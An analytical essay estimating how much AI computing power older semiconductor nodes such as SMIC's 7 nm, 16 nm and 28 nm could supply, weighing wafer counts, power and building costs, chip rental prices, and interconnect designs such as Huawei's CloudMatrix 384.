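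Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's future N+4 process could shorten the rows to 198 nm and space the gates 54 nm apart, giving 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm. This would require quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer, and probably two. N+5 could reach 163.6 million by moving power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer, but SMIC would have to learn to thin wafers and align patterns on both sides.

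Each step is plausible, but the difficulties add up. Even N+5 would be only 44% denser than N+3, and less than three-quarters as dense as the 3 nm process used for Rubin, which Epoch AI puts at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. The realistic gain within three years is the 20% that N+4 offers over N+3, since Epoch expects Huawei's first AI chip on N+4 in late 2028. Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic in its AI chips only after that.

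### The argument over 7 nm fabs

Patel's interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, based his case for reopening 7 nm fabs on 16-bit arithmetic. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second. He put Nvidia's B100, a Blackwell chip on a 4 nm process, at a little over 1,000 trillion, about three times as much. Some of that gain came from better design, which engineers could repeat at 7 nm, so he reasoned that the process contributed little and that a 7 nm wafer might lose only half the computing.

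Patel replied that 16-bit figures leave out much of the progress, because Nvidia designed its later chips for narrower formats, starting with 8-bit in Hopper. He added that large models run across many chips, so slower links and memory widen the gap.

They were also comparing whole packages. A B100 has two large dies and an A100 has one, so the gain per die in the interviewer's example is only about 1.6-fold.

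The same correction helps to explain the much larger gap between the A100 and Rubin, which also has two main dies. By Epoch AI's figures, Rubin should reach about 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, or 112 times the A100's 16-bit rate. This breaks down as follows:

- Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers gives a factor of 7, since Rubin's own 16-bit rate is about 5,000 trillion.
- Using two dies instead of one gives a factor of 2.
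- That leaves a factor of 8 for each die at 16 bits.

The node accounts for only part of the last factor. TSMC's series gives 1.8 times as much circuitry per die, and AnandTech's figures suggest that it could run up to 1.3 times as fast. The remaining factor of 3.4 comes from better design and more power. (An A100 card can draw as little as 250 W, against up to 700 W for an H100 with a die of about the same size.)

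The interviewer was right that most of the progress since the A100 did not come from smaller transistors, but the proposal only makes sense with a new chip, rather than more A100s. The A100 has no 4-bit floating-point format, and its 8-bit integer rate is 624 trillion operations a second. For work that Rubin can do in 4 bits, an A100 die would do about a twenty-eighth as much as a Rubin die.

A new 7 nm chip could use the newer number formats. Huawei's Ascend 950 supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating point, which the 910C lacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Designers could also leave out the 64-bit arithmetic that Nvidia includes for scientific computing, improve how data moves around the chip, and put several dies in one package. On-chip memory would carry over fairly well because it has shrunk so little on newer processes.

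They could not copy the number of transistors per die or the energy per operation. Patel says some of Rubin's other improvements would also be impossible at 7 nm, even in a new design, but he doesn't list them.

### What a 7 nm wafer is worth

The interviewer's guess of 150,000 wafers a month is 1.8 million a year. A Rubin gigawatt takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, so ignoring the few 5 nm wafers, the result would be:

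- 33 Rubin-equivalent gigawatts a year if a 7 nm wafer does as much as a 3 nm wafer
- 16 if it does half as much
- 3 if it does a tenth as much

Even the first figure is well short of the 50 or 100 gigawatts the interviewer hoped for. If each wafer provided half as much computing, 50 gigawatts would take 460,000 wafers a month, about three times his guess.

TSMC's power figures suggest that half is slightly too high, even for an excellent design. A 7 nm chip needs 2.3 times as much energy as a 3 nm chip to do the same work. If cooling limits both chips to the same heat per square millimetre, the 7 nm chip can do 44% as many operations per square millimetre (1 ÷ 2.3). A design better than Rubin's could beat this, but the same ideas would improve 3 nm chips too.

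The lower end of the range comes from a real chip. The Ascend 950 should do 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second on about 800 mm² of main dies. Rubin should do 17.5 times as much on roughly twice the area, so the Ascend does between an eighth and a ninth as much per square millimetre. The first card to use the chip is slower than planned, at 1,560 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). That lowers the ratio to about an eleventh. A tenth is therefore a fair figure for existing hardware, though SMIC's yields could make the ratio worse per wafer.

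I think a better design, such as a 7 nm version of Nvidia's B300, could do more than this. The B300, a late Blackwell chip, does 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second on two full-size dies made on a 5 nm-class node. In TSMC's series, the same work takes about 1.55 times as much power at 7 nm as at 5 nm, so a 7 nm version with the same area and heat would do about 8,700 trillion operations a second, or a quarter of Rubin's rate. Nobody has built this chip, but it would need no inventions beyond those in chips Nvidia already sells.

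*Defying Moore* is much more optimistic. It estimates that moving from 7 nm to 3 nm makes language models run only 1.45 times faster, so a 7 nm chip would run them at 69% of a 3 nm chip's speed. The estimate divides a program's running time into arithmetic, waiting for memory, and other delays. A better node greatly speeds up the arithmetic and somewhat reduces the other delays, but the estimate assumes no gain in memory bandwidth.

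**speed-up = 1 ÷ (memory share + arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic speed-up + delay share ÷ delay speed-up)**

The result depends heavily on the shares of running time spent on arithmetic and memory. The model compares every node with a 12 nm chip and gives them all the same memory bandwidth, so memory takes about half the running time by 7 nm. But in the article's measurements on a real A100, BERT, an early language model, spent 73% of its time on operations limited by arithmetic, 17% on those limited by memory and 9% on other delays. With these shares, the same formula gives a speed-up of about 2.6, so a 7 nm chip would do 38% as much work. Newer chips also have more memory bandwidth (22 terabytes a second for Rubin, up from 8 for Blackwell), so the real gap is wider.

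| Comparison | 7 nm-class share | Work it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| *Defying Moore*, equal memory bandwidth | 69% | Language models that often wait for memory |
| TSMC, same heat per mm² | 44% | Arithmetic, with a design as good as Rubin's |
| *Defying Moore*, with its A100 measurements | 38% | BERT |
| B300 moved to 7 nm | 25% | 4-bit arithmetic |
| Ascend 950 | 9–12% | 4-bit arithmetic |

Arithmetic speed limits most of the work in training and in prefill, when a model reads its prompt. For this work, the evidence favours a conversion factor of a tenth for today's older-node chips and about a quarter for a very good new one. At the guessed 150,000 wafers a month, those factors give 3 to 8 gigawatts.

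The ratio is better for decode, the stage in which a model generates its answer one token at a time. The chip has to keep reading the model's weights from memory, so memory bandwidth usually matters more than arithmetic. The version of the Ascend 950 designed for decode has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Per square millimetre of processor, that is a little over a third of Rubin's bandwidth. A 7 nm chip could come closer to parity with more and faster memory, if enough of that memory were available. Losses between chips will reduce these shares further for all kinds of work.

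SMIC may have more wafers than the previous section assumed. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, while Nikkei Asia's sources gave a starting figure of under 20,000. But at a tenth of Rubin's computing per wafer, even 60,000 wafers a month would provide only 1.3 gigawatts a year.

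### Falling back to 16 nm or 28 nm

The same method gives a rough estimate for older wafers. A B300 moved to 28 nm would need nearly 14 times the power for the same work. With the same area and heat output, the chip would do about 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, or 3% of Rubin's rate. A million 28 nm wafers would then add half a gigawatt. TSMC's series may exaggerate the penalty for a chip that is always busy, because some of the power used at 28 nm leaks through idle transistors. But even with no limit on heat, a 28 nm wafer holds only a tenth as much circuitry as a 3 nm wafer, and the circuits are slower.

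At 16 nm, the result is 12%, or about 2 gigawatts per million wafers. The large improvement over 28 nm comes mainly from the switch to fin-shaped transistors, which leak much less current. In a build-out using older fabs, each of the relatively scarce 12–16 nm wafers would therefore be worth about four of the plentiful 28 nm ones.

*Defying Moore* makes a stronger claim for 12 nm. Its simulated chip, Galileo, has simpler cores than an Nvidia processor and wastes less energy moving data. A nearly full-size version does 590 trillion 16-bit operations a second. On a set of older AI models, it averages 1.4 times the performance of an H100 when running them and 1.1 times when training them. It does worse than the H100 at training BERT because Nvidia uses 8-bit arithmetic there, which a 12 nm chip could also do.

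If Galileo worked as simulated, good design would help more than moving forward a full process node. But a simulation leaves out many problems that arise in a finished chip, and the H100 is two generations behind Rubin. Galileo's peak speed is about a quarter of a Rubin die's 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its designers did not test it on models spread across many chips.

The table applies these shares to the wafer counts in the running example. It covers work limited by arithmetic and treats all 8–45 nm wafers as 28 nm.

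| Wafers available | 7 nm class at a tenth | 7 nm class at a quarter | 7 nm class at 44% | Added by 8–45 nm wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one year, low | 1 GW | 2 GW | 4 GW | 0 |
| After one year, high | 5 GW | 14 GW | 24 GW | 2 GW |
| After three years, low | 3 GW | 8 GW | 14 GW | 1 GW |
| After three years, high | 16 GW | 41 GW | 72 GW | 8 GW |

All the figures are Rubin-equivalent gigawatts a year. Even with the highest wafer count and a 7 nm design as good as Rubin's, the total is 80, short of the 100 in the example. With a very good design that someone could start on now, the total is about 50.

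## Price the extra power

Older chips would use several times as much electricity as Rubin to provide the computing in the last table. Electricity is cheap compared with AI chips. A constant one-gigawatt load uses 8.76 billion kWh a year, which costs about $0.53 billion at 6 cents per kWh, while a gigawatt of leading-edge capacity costs about $50 billion to build. But inefficient chips also need more buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, which cost more than the electricity.

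### What a gigawatt costs without its chips

If older chips need five times as much power as Rubin for the same work, replacing one gigawatt of Rubin takes four extra gigawatts. The extra electricity costs $2.1 billion a year.

Foxconn, which assembles many of Nvidia's servers, puts the cost of a Rubin data centre at up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The 3,557 server racks cost roughly $9.1 million each, or $32.4 billion in total, which leaves $14.6 billion, or 31%, for everything else. The investment firm Bernstein similarly attributes close to a third of the cost to mechanical and electrical systems, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Groww, an investment platform, gives a lower figure of $11.3 billion per gigawatt in 2026.

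Comparing these sums with an electricity bill requires converting them to annual costs. Epoch AI multiplies the upfront cost by a factor that covers wear and interest: 0.13 for buildings and 0.24 for servers, which don't last as long.

| Four extra gigawatts | Upfront | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at 6 cents | – | $2.1 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | $45–58 billion | $5.9–7.6 billion |
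| Total | | $8.0–9.7 billion |

The extra buildings cost about three times as much as the extra electricity. Together they cost nearly as much per year as a complete gigawatt of Rubin, which costs about $10 billion by the same method.

The table leaves out power plants because the price of grid electricity already includes them, but a developer who builds a plant on site pays for it directly. Patel and his interviewer put the cost at $1,500 per kilowatt for an efficient gas plant and up to $3,500 for the alternatives. The plant also needs more capacity than the servers draw. Patel adds 20–30% for losses and cooling, and grid operators like to keep about 20% in reserve, so a gigawatt of servers needs roughly 1.5 gigawatts of plant. At Epoch's rate for buildings, the plant alone adds 3 to 8 cents to each kWh that the servers use, before fuel. Six cents is therefore a low price for a data centre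 with its own plant. Foxconn's estimate of the annual power bill, $1.3 billion, implies about 15 cents per kWh.

### When a free chip stops paying

Even a chip that costs nothing can be too expensive to run. Let F be the annual cost of housing and powering one gigawatt, and C the annual cost of the servers in a new gigawatt. If the old chips need r times as much power for the same work, they cost r × F, while new ones cost C + F. The old chips stop paying when

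**r = 1 + C ÷ F**

With Foxconn's figures, C is about $7.8 billion a year.

| Conditions | F, per year | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Free electricity | $1.9 billion | 5.1 |
| 6 cents per kWh | $2.4 billion | 4.2 |
| 15 cents per kWh | $3.2 billion | 3.4 |
| 6 cents, in buildings that would otherwise stand empty | $0.5 billion | 16 |

The price of electricity matters little. Even free power raises the limit only from about four to five, because the buildings still cost money. Groww's lower building cost also gives about five, with electricity at 6 cents. Similarly, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, China has cheaper electricity, but the United States can still build much more cost-efficient data centres because it has better chips.

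A ratio of four to five also fits how long companies expect chips to last. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 34% a year according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and by about 40% according to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026). At those rates, new chips are 4.2 times as efficient as chips made four to five years earlier. Patel's own cost model writes chips off over five years.

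A well-designed 7 nm chip, which needs 2.3 times Rubin's power in TSMC's series, is therefore worth running if it is cheap enough. A 16 nm chip, at 4.7 times, is borderline, and a 28 nm chip, at 20 times, isn't worth running even if it is free. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, suggests a smaller power penalty for the oldest nodes, with arithmetic at 45 nm taking only 2.1–4.3 times as much energy as at 7 nm. The oldest chips would still need up to ten times Rubin's power.

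### When power is scarce

The break-even ratio changes if a developer has one gigawatt of power and can't get another. Old chips then take up space that Rubin could use. Let V be the rental value of a gigawatt of Rubin. Filling the site with Rubin earns V − C after paying for the servers, and filling it with free old chips earns V ÷ r. The site costs the same either way, so the old chips win only if

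**r < V ÷ (V − C)**

Patel's interviewer put the rent for a gigawatt at $10–13 billion a year. At $13 billion, the limit falls to 2.5. At $20 billion, it falls to 1.6, which rules out even an excellent 7 nm chip. As computing becomes more valuable, it makes less sense to use limited power on inefficient hardware, as long as new chips are for sale.

Delay is expensive for the same reason. If a gigawatt of Rubin chips waits a year for its power connection, it loses $10–13 billion of computing, as much as its electricity would cost over 20 years at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. So developers will pay a lot for power that arrives sooner. Patel expects about half of the capacity added near the end of the decade to have its own generation on site, which almost always costs more than the grid but avoids permits and connection queues. By his figures, doubling the price of power raises the cost of running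 an H100 only from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour.

Old-node systems suffer more from delays than Rubin does, because they need several times as many sites and connections for the same computing.

### The 2020 case against old chips

Saif Khan and Alexander Mann made the best-known argument against making AI chips on old nodes in *AI chips*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They compared what the same hypothetical chip would cost to make and run if built on different nodes. The chip has 90.7 billion transistors, which take up 610 mm² at 5 nm, according to 3DTested's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed*.

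Khan and Mann estimated wafer prices from TSMC's accounts. They worked out how much of TSMC's investment each wafer uses up, then added other costs and profit in the proportions that TSMC had averaged from 2004 to 2018. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* gives the results:

| Node | Price per wafer | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 |
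| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 |

A 16 nm wafer is much cheaper than a 5 nm one, but it holds only about 12 of these chips instead of 71, so each chip costs more. Electricity widens the gap. If the 5 nm version draws 250 W, a year of electricity at 6 cents per kWh costs $131. By TSMC's figures, the 16 nm version would need about three times as much power, so within ten months its electricity would cost more than the chip.

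CSET concluded that using older AI chips raises costs at least tenfold. Khan (2020), in *Why AI Chips Matter*, gives the same factor of ten over a three-year life, but he counts everything at 16 nm and below as state of the art, so his figure is not an argument against 7 nm. A 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu gives a higher figure of 33 times, but Buteau, in *Compute is not a commodity*, warns that this figure depends on the chip, the electricity price and how busy the chip is.

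Scotten Jones, whose company sells cost models to chipmakers, criticised how Khan and Mann estimated wafer prices. They applied the same profit margin to every node and kept depreciating equipment that TSMC had already written off. In *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020), Jones found their prices too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not by an order of magnitude. Correcting the prices would make old nodes look even worse.

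The more important weakness for a post-AGI scenario is that the comparison assumes buyers can get as many new chips as they want at a stable price close to production cost, which they can't in 2026. A Rubin rack costs $9.1 million. Its share of a gigawatt is 281 kW, which costs about $150,000 a year at 6 cents per kWh, so the rack costs as much as about 60 years of its electricity. In the 2020 model, a chip could cost less than two years of its electricity.

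Khan and Mann's approach still makes sense for a government that controls the whole supply chain, since much of the rack's price is profit. Patel puts Nvidia's margin above 70%. If 70% of the rack price were profit, the racks would cost about $10 billion per gigawatt to make, and the break-even ratio would fall to about two. (This is an extreme case, because Nvidia doesn't make everything in the rack.) At that ratio, a 7 nm chip would be borderline, unless the government had already bought every leading-edge chip the fabs could make.

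### What a shortage does to old chips

If nobody can buy more new chips, the cost of a new chip no longer sets the limit. An old chip is worth running as long as its computing is worth more than its power and housing, so the break-even ratio becomes

**r = V ÷ F**

At 6 cents per kWh, the ratio is 5.3 if the rental value is $13 billion and 8 if it is $20 billion. When power was the scarce resource, the ratio at $20 billion was 1.6. A 28 nm chip that needs 20 times Rubin's power would require a rental value of about $49 billion, four or five times the current level.

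The rental market in 2026 shows how strong this effect can be. Patel explains that if new chips had been plentiful, the price of renting an H100 should have fallen from about $2 an hour in 2024 to $1 in 2026, and to $0.70 once Rubin was common. Instead, the hourly price on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Some customers renewed their H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, with terms running to 2028. By August, the median hourly price without a long contract was $3.38 for an H100 and $7.98 for the much newer B300, according to Akash Network (2026), which sells cloud computing. The cloud company Nebius then raised its H100 prices by about 17% from October, according to Kavout's *Why are NVIDIA H100 GPU rental prices surging by 40%*.

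Electricity is a tiny part of these prices. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates that an H100 uses about 1.4 kW on average, including cooling and other equipment. At 6 cents per kWh, that costs about 8 cents an hour. Power would have to cost $1.68 per kWh to equal the full $2.35 hourly price.

The H100 is an old chip, but it isn't made on an old node, since its process uses EUV. The 7 nm A100 is a better test, and its rental price has also risen, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise*. But A100 owners already have the buildings, memory and power connections that a new 7 nm chip would need. The rental market is therefore strong evidence for keeping old chips running, but weaker evidence for making more of them.

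For now, chips seem to be scarcer than power. TSMC's chief executive has said that the bottleneck is his company's wafer supply, not power consumption, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

### Would energy be abundant after AGI?

Patel makes a good case that power can grow quickly even without AGI. Only three companies make the large turbines for the most efficient gas plants, and his interviewer recalled that together they build about 60 gigawatts of capacity a year. Data centres can also use smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines, piston engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Patel counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment alone. He expects each of these technologies to supply tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade, and hundreds in total.

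He also thinks data centres could use about 20% of the US grid's capacity, or 200 gigawatts, that now sits idle except at peak demand. Batteries or backup plants would cover the peaks, though he admits that changing the regulations won't be easy.

Workers are a tighter limit. The 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers, so building 100 gigawatts at once would take about 400,000. For comparison, the United States has roughly 800,000 electricians. Factories can reduce the work on site by shipping whole rows of servers with the cooling and wiring already in place, and after AGI, robots could do much of the rest. Power is a better candidate for very fast growth than lithography because many more companies can make power equipment, and it needs far less precision.

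*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* takes the opposite view, that energy is a harder problem than chip manufacturing, because chip costs could plausibly plummet while the laws of physics constrain electricity. Electricity was only about a tenth of the cost of renting an A100 in 2023, but it would dominate if chips became nearly free. That doesn't help old chips, because if AGI makes new chips cheap, C falls and the break-even ratio drops towards one. Old nodes need cheap power and buildings while the best chips stay scarce.

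Even with robots, the need for equipment, land and cooling would slow things down, though none of these is a hard limit at the scale of the running example. Every power source needs transformers, which account for about 5% of a data centre's cost in Bernstein's breakdown, and a system that draws five times the power needs about five times the transformer capacity. Solar power also needs land. At a yearly average of 15 W per square metre, a round figure for a sunny place, solar farms supplying 600 gigawatts would cover 40,000 km², about the size of Switzerland. Almost all the electricity ends up as heat, and removing one gigawatt of it by evaporation takes about 400 litres of water a second. Dry cooling avoids this water use but needs more equipment.

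### Power for the running example

The table shows the power needed for one year's additions in the running example, first for the full 100 Rubin-equivalent gigawatts and then for the amount of compute that the wafers in the previous section could provide. A B300 moved to 7 nm does a quarter of Rubin's arithmetic, so the table lists four times Rubin's power for the same work. This is probably a little too high, because Rubin draws more power than the B300.

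| Case | Rubin-equivalent GW | Times Rubin's power | GW of systems | Cost without chips | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full example, 7 nm design as good as Rubin | 100 | 2.3 | 230 | $2.6–3.4 trillion | 8% |
| Full example, five times the power | 100 | 5 | 500 | $5.7–7.3 trillion | 18% |
| 7 nm wafers after three years, low | 8 | 4 | 30 | $0.4–0.5 trillion | 1% |
| 7 nm wafers after three years, high | 41 | 4 | 160 | $1.9–2.4 trillion | 6% |
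| 28 nm wafers after three years, high | 8 | 20 | 160 | $1.8–2.3 trillion | 6% |

The last column adds 25% for losses and cooling, and is based on world electricity of about 30,000 TWh a year, the figure in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*.

At five times the power, the buildings and equipment alone for the full example would cost more than the $5 trillion needed for 100 gigawatts of Rubin including chips. The systems would also need about 750 gigawatts of new power plants every year, more than 12 times what the three large turbine makers produce annually. Patel thinks the world could eventually add a terawatt of power a year, but these systems would leave little of it for anyone else.

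The 7 nm wafers in the high case would need about 200 gigawatts after losses. That is within the range Patel considers possible by 2030, so wafers would probably run out before power does. The 28 nm wafers would need just as much power for a fifth of the computing.

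## Join many weaker chips with packaging and networks

Four chips, each with a quarter of Rubin's speed, can replace one Rubin chip only if they can share its work without waiting for each other. Large AI models already run across many chips, and using weaker chips means spreading each model across even more.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, is a useful example because several companies have described how they run it. Its 671 billion parameters, the numbers set in training, take up 671 GB at 8 bits each. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the parameters alone fill more than eight H100s, and the chips must also store data about every conversation in progress.

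DeepSeek spreads the model across many more chips. Patel says its production system used 160 processors. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of 32 for prefill and 144 for decode. With more chips, each one has fewer parameters to read from memory for each token and more room for conversations.

The drawback is the traffic between chips. Most layers of the model contain 256 alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token uses eight of them. The experts are on different chips, so the system must send the token's data to all eight, wait for the results and combine them before the next layer can start. It does this dozens of times per token.

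### The bandwidth ladder

Moving data over longer distances is slower and takes more energy. According to Patel's figures, bandwidth is at least ten times lower on the links within a rack than inside a chip, and about ten times lower again between racks.

| Route | Data per second, per chip | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Within a die | Tens to hundreds of terabytes | About 0.1 picojoules per mm |
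| Between two dies in one package | Up to about 10 terabytes | 0.3–1 picojoules |
| Between packages in a rack, over copper | About 1 terabyte | About 5 picojoules |
| Between racks, over optical fibre | 0.05–0.1 terabytes | About 14 picojoules |

The energy figures for the first three rows are typical engineering values. The fibre figure comes from Huawei's newest optical hardware, which replaces 48,000 modules of 800 gigabits a second and saves 550 kW, according to 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*. Dividing the power saved by the modules' total data rate gives 14 picojoules per bit. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000 modules, which would raise the result to 17, but 48,000 better matches the new hardware's capacity (5,500 units of 7.2 terabits a second).

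Delays in moving data between chips are a bigger problem than the energy it takes, because an expensive chip does nothing useful while it waits. Sending a terabyte a second takes about 40 W over copper and 110 W over fibre, compared with the kilowatt or more that a new AI processor draws.

### Why Blackwell is so far ahead of Hopper

The 20-fold gap Patel reports between Hopper and Blackwell, which are made on the same class of node, shows how much links can matter. The models he compares, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5, run in 8-bit arithmetic, so Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic helps little. Peak speed accounts for a factor of only two or three. The remaining factor of 7 to 10 comes from memory, faster links and the number of chips they connect, which is eight in a standard Hopper server and 72 in a Blackwell rack.

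The gap is so large partly because, at 100 tokens a second, each token has only 10 milliseconds to pass through about 60 layers. That leaves less than 0.2 milliseconds per layer, including the exchanges between chips. A system with slow links can work on other users' tokens while it waits, but then every user gets a slower answer.

Zuo and colleagues measured this trade-off on a Huawei system. With a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, each processor handled 96 conversations at once and produced 1,943 tokens a second. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, each handled only eight conversations and produced 538 tokens a second, 72% fewer.

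Blackwell gained more from better links and system design than from its extra arithmetic, without moving to a new node, and a 7 nm chip could adopt some of the same improvements. But matching the same total arithmetic takes more chips if each one is weaker. If each package has a quarter of Rubin's arithmetic, matching one rack of 72 Rubin packages takes four racks of 72. Three-quarters of the packages that any chip has to reach are then in other racks, over ordinary links that are ten times slower than those within a rack.

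### Smaller dies waste less silicon

Packaging can recover some of the computing that older processes lose to defects, because yield falls exponentially with die area. Epoch AI's phone-chip example implies 0.0026 defects per mm². At that density, take a wafer with room for sixty 800 mm² dies or 240 dies of 200 mm²:

- The large dies yield 12%, so the wafer gives seven or eight good ones.
- The small dies yield 59%, so it gives about 143, enough for 35 packages of four.

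Each package has as much silicon as one large die, so the wafer provides nearly five times as much working silicon. This gain depends on testing the small dies, or chiplets, before joining them. Four untested chiplets would all work only 12% of the time (0.59⁴), the same as the large die. Packaging will also ruin some packages, but few at TSMC. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) puts the company's packaging yields above 98%.

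With a cleaner process, at 0.001 defects per mm², the yields are 45% for the large die and 82% for the chiplets, so chiplets provide only 1.8 times as much working silicon. Chiplets therefore help more when the defect rate is high. The real gains are smaller in both cases, because designers can salvage some faulty large dies and because chiplets need extra circuits to communicate. Moving data between dies also increases energy use, as Sudarshan, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *CarbonPATH*, which describes a design tool for chiplet systems.

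### From packages to whole wafers

There are several ways to join dies side by side. The simplest is fan-out packaging, which sets them in a moulding compound and connects them with wires 6–10 micrometres wide. Intel's EMIB uses small silicon bridges where two dies meet, with wiring as fine as 2 micrometres. An interposer puts a single large piece of silicon under all the dies. (Manufacturers can also stack dies, which shortens the wires but makes cooling harder.)

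None of this requires a leading-edge node. The wiring is thousands of times coarser than the feature sizes that node names suggest. Sudarshan and colleagues' design tool includes compute chiplets at 7, 10, 14, 22 and 28 nm.

Some companies have built processors the size of a wafer. Tesla's Dojo joined 25 separate 7 nm dies in one package. Patel says it is probably still the best chip for convolutional neural networks, which are used mainly for images, but it runs transformers, the design behind language models, poorly. Dojo had no room for HBM. Tesla later cancelled the project, then restarted it.

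The American company Cerebras makes a whole wafer into one processor instead of cutting it into chips. It made its first version at 16 nm in 2019, followed by 7 nm in 2021 and 5 nm in 2024. A processor this large always has defects, so Cerebras adds spare cores and routes data around the faulty ones. Leaving the wafer whole keeps a huge amount of traffic on the silicon, where data moves fastest.

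Wafer-sized processors are limited by their memory. The 7 nm Cerebras processor has 40 GB of on-chip memory, so holding DeepSeek-R1 entirely on such processors would take 17 wafers. The same wafers could instead be cut into about 1,000 ordinary dies, before subtracting defective ones. A wafer-sized processor can be a good choice for very fast answers, but it uses a limited supply of wafers inefficiently.

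### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the best test of joining many weaker chips because it is a commercial product with published measurements. It connects 384 Ascend 910C processors, each with two dies, so they work as one machine, which Huawei calls a supernode.

The processors sit in 48 servers across 12 racks, and another four racks hold network switches. Each server has seven switch chips, each connected to a separate group of 16 switch chips in the network racks. The links out of a server have as much capacity as those inside it, so traffic between servers doesn't have to squeeze through a narrower connection. Zuo and colleagues report that communicating with another server, rather than within the same one, reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay. In effect, Huawei has extended the fast connections usually confined to one rack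 across all 16.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses 6,912 optical transceivers, most of them for the network inside the supernode (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*). Nvidia announced a similar system with 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production, because the optics and two layers of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Reliability is hard to achieve with so many parts. Even if each transceiver lasted a million hours on average, one of Huawei's 6,912 would fail about every six days.

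The table compares CloudMatrix with the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell processors. The power and link figures are from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 |
| Peak 16-bit operations a second | 300,000 trillion | 180,000 trillion |
| System power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
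| Watts per trillion operations a second | 1.87 | 0.81 |
| Link bandwidth per processor, one way | 0.35 terabytes a second | 0.9 terabytes a second |

Huawei's processors have slower links than Nvidia's, but they also compute more slowly. For each unit of peak arithmetic, CloudMatrix has about a quarter more link bandwidth than Nvidia's rack. Its total memory bandwidth is 2.1 times that of Nvidia's rack.

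The main drawback is power use. CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much power per operation by these figures, or 2.5 times according to Patel and colleagues. In TSMC's series, the move from 7 nm to 5 nm accounts for a factor of about 1.55, which leaves about 1.5 or 1.6 for chip design and networking. The optics can't account for much of this, because at 14 picojoules per bit, all 6,912 transceivers would draw about 40 kW, or 7% of the total.

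CloudMatrix is also weak evidence of what SMIC can manufacture. Patel and colleagues found that, as of April 2025, most 910C processors contained 7 nm dies from TSMC, which Huawei had obtained through another company.

### What CloudMatrix achieves in use

Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 processors, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. They compared the results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 and the H800, a Chinese-market version with slower links.

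We can calculate system efficiency from these results. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and each parameter takes about two operations, for a total of about 74 billion operations per token. The Ascend's peak is about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with about 1,980 trillion for the H100.

| | Prefill, tokens a second | Share of peak | Decode, tokens a second | Share of peak |
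|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix | 5,655 | 28% | 1,943 | 10% |
| H100 | 6,288 | 24% | 2,172 | 8% |

All the rates are per processor. The Ascend does about 90% as much work as an H100 and reaches a slightly higher share of its own peak speed. Each Ascend's share of the system uses about 1.46 kW, similar to the estimated 1.4 kW for an H100 with cooling and other equipment.

One of the tests also shows that the network reduces the time processors spend on communication. Zuo and colleagues split the work into two batches so that each processor could calculate for one while exchanging data for the other. This raised decode output by only 6–9% on CloudMatrix, whereas the developers of SGLang, the software used in the H100 comparison, reported a 35% gain on H100 clusters. The H100s gained more because they had been spending more time on communication.

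These results deserve some caution because the paper comes from Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow. A Huawei scientist said the aim was "to build confidence" in Chinese processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. The prefill rate in the paper's abstract, 6,688 tokens a second, assumes that work is spread perfectly evenly across the experts, so the table uses the ordinary result instead.

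The comparison with Hopper also makes CloudMatrix look better than it would against Blackwell, its real competitor. Zuo and colleagues did not test it against a GB200 or report results at 100 tokens a second, where Patel puts Blackwell 20 times ahead of Hopper. CloudMatrix should lose less than Hopper at that speed because its fast network connects far more processors, but nobody has published a measurement of how much less.

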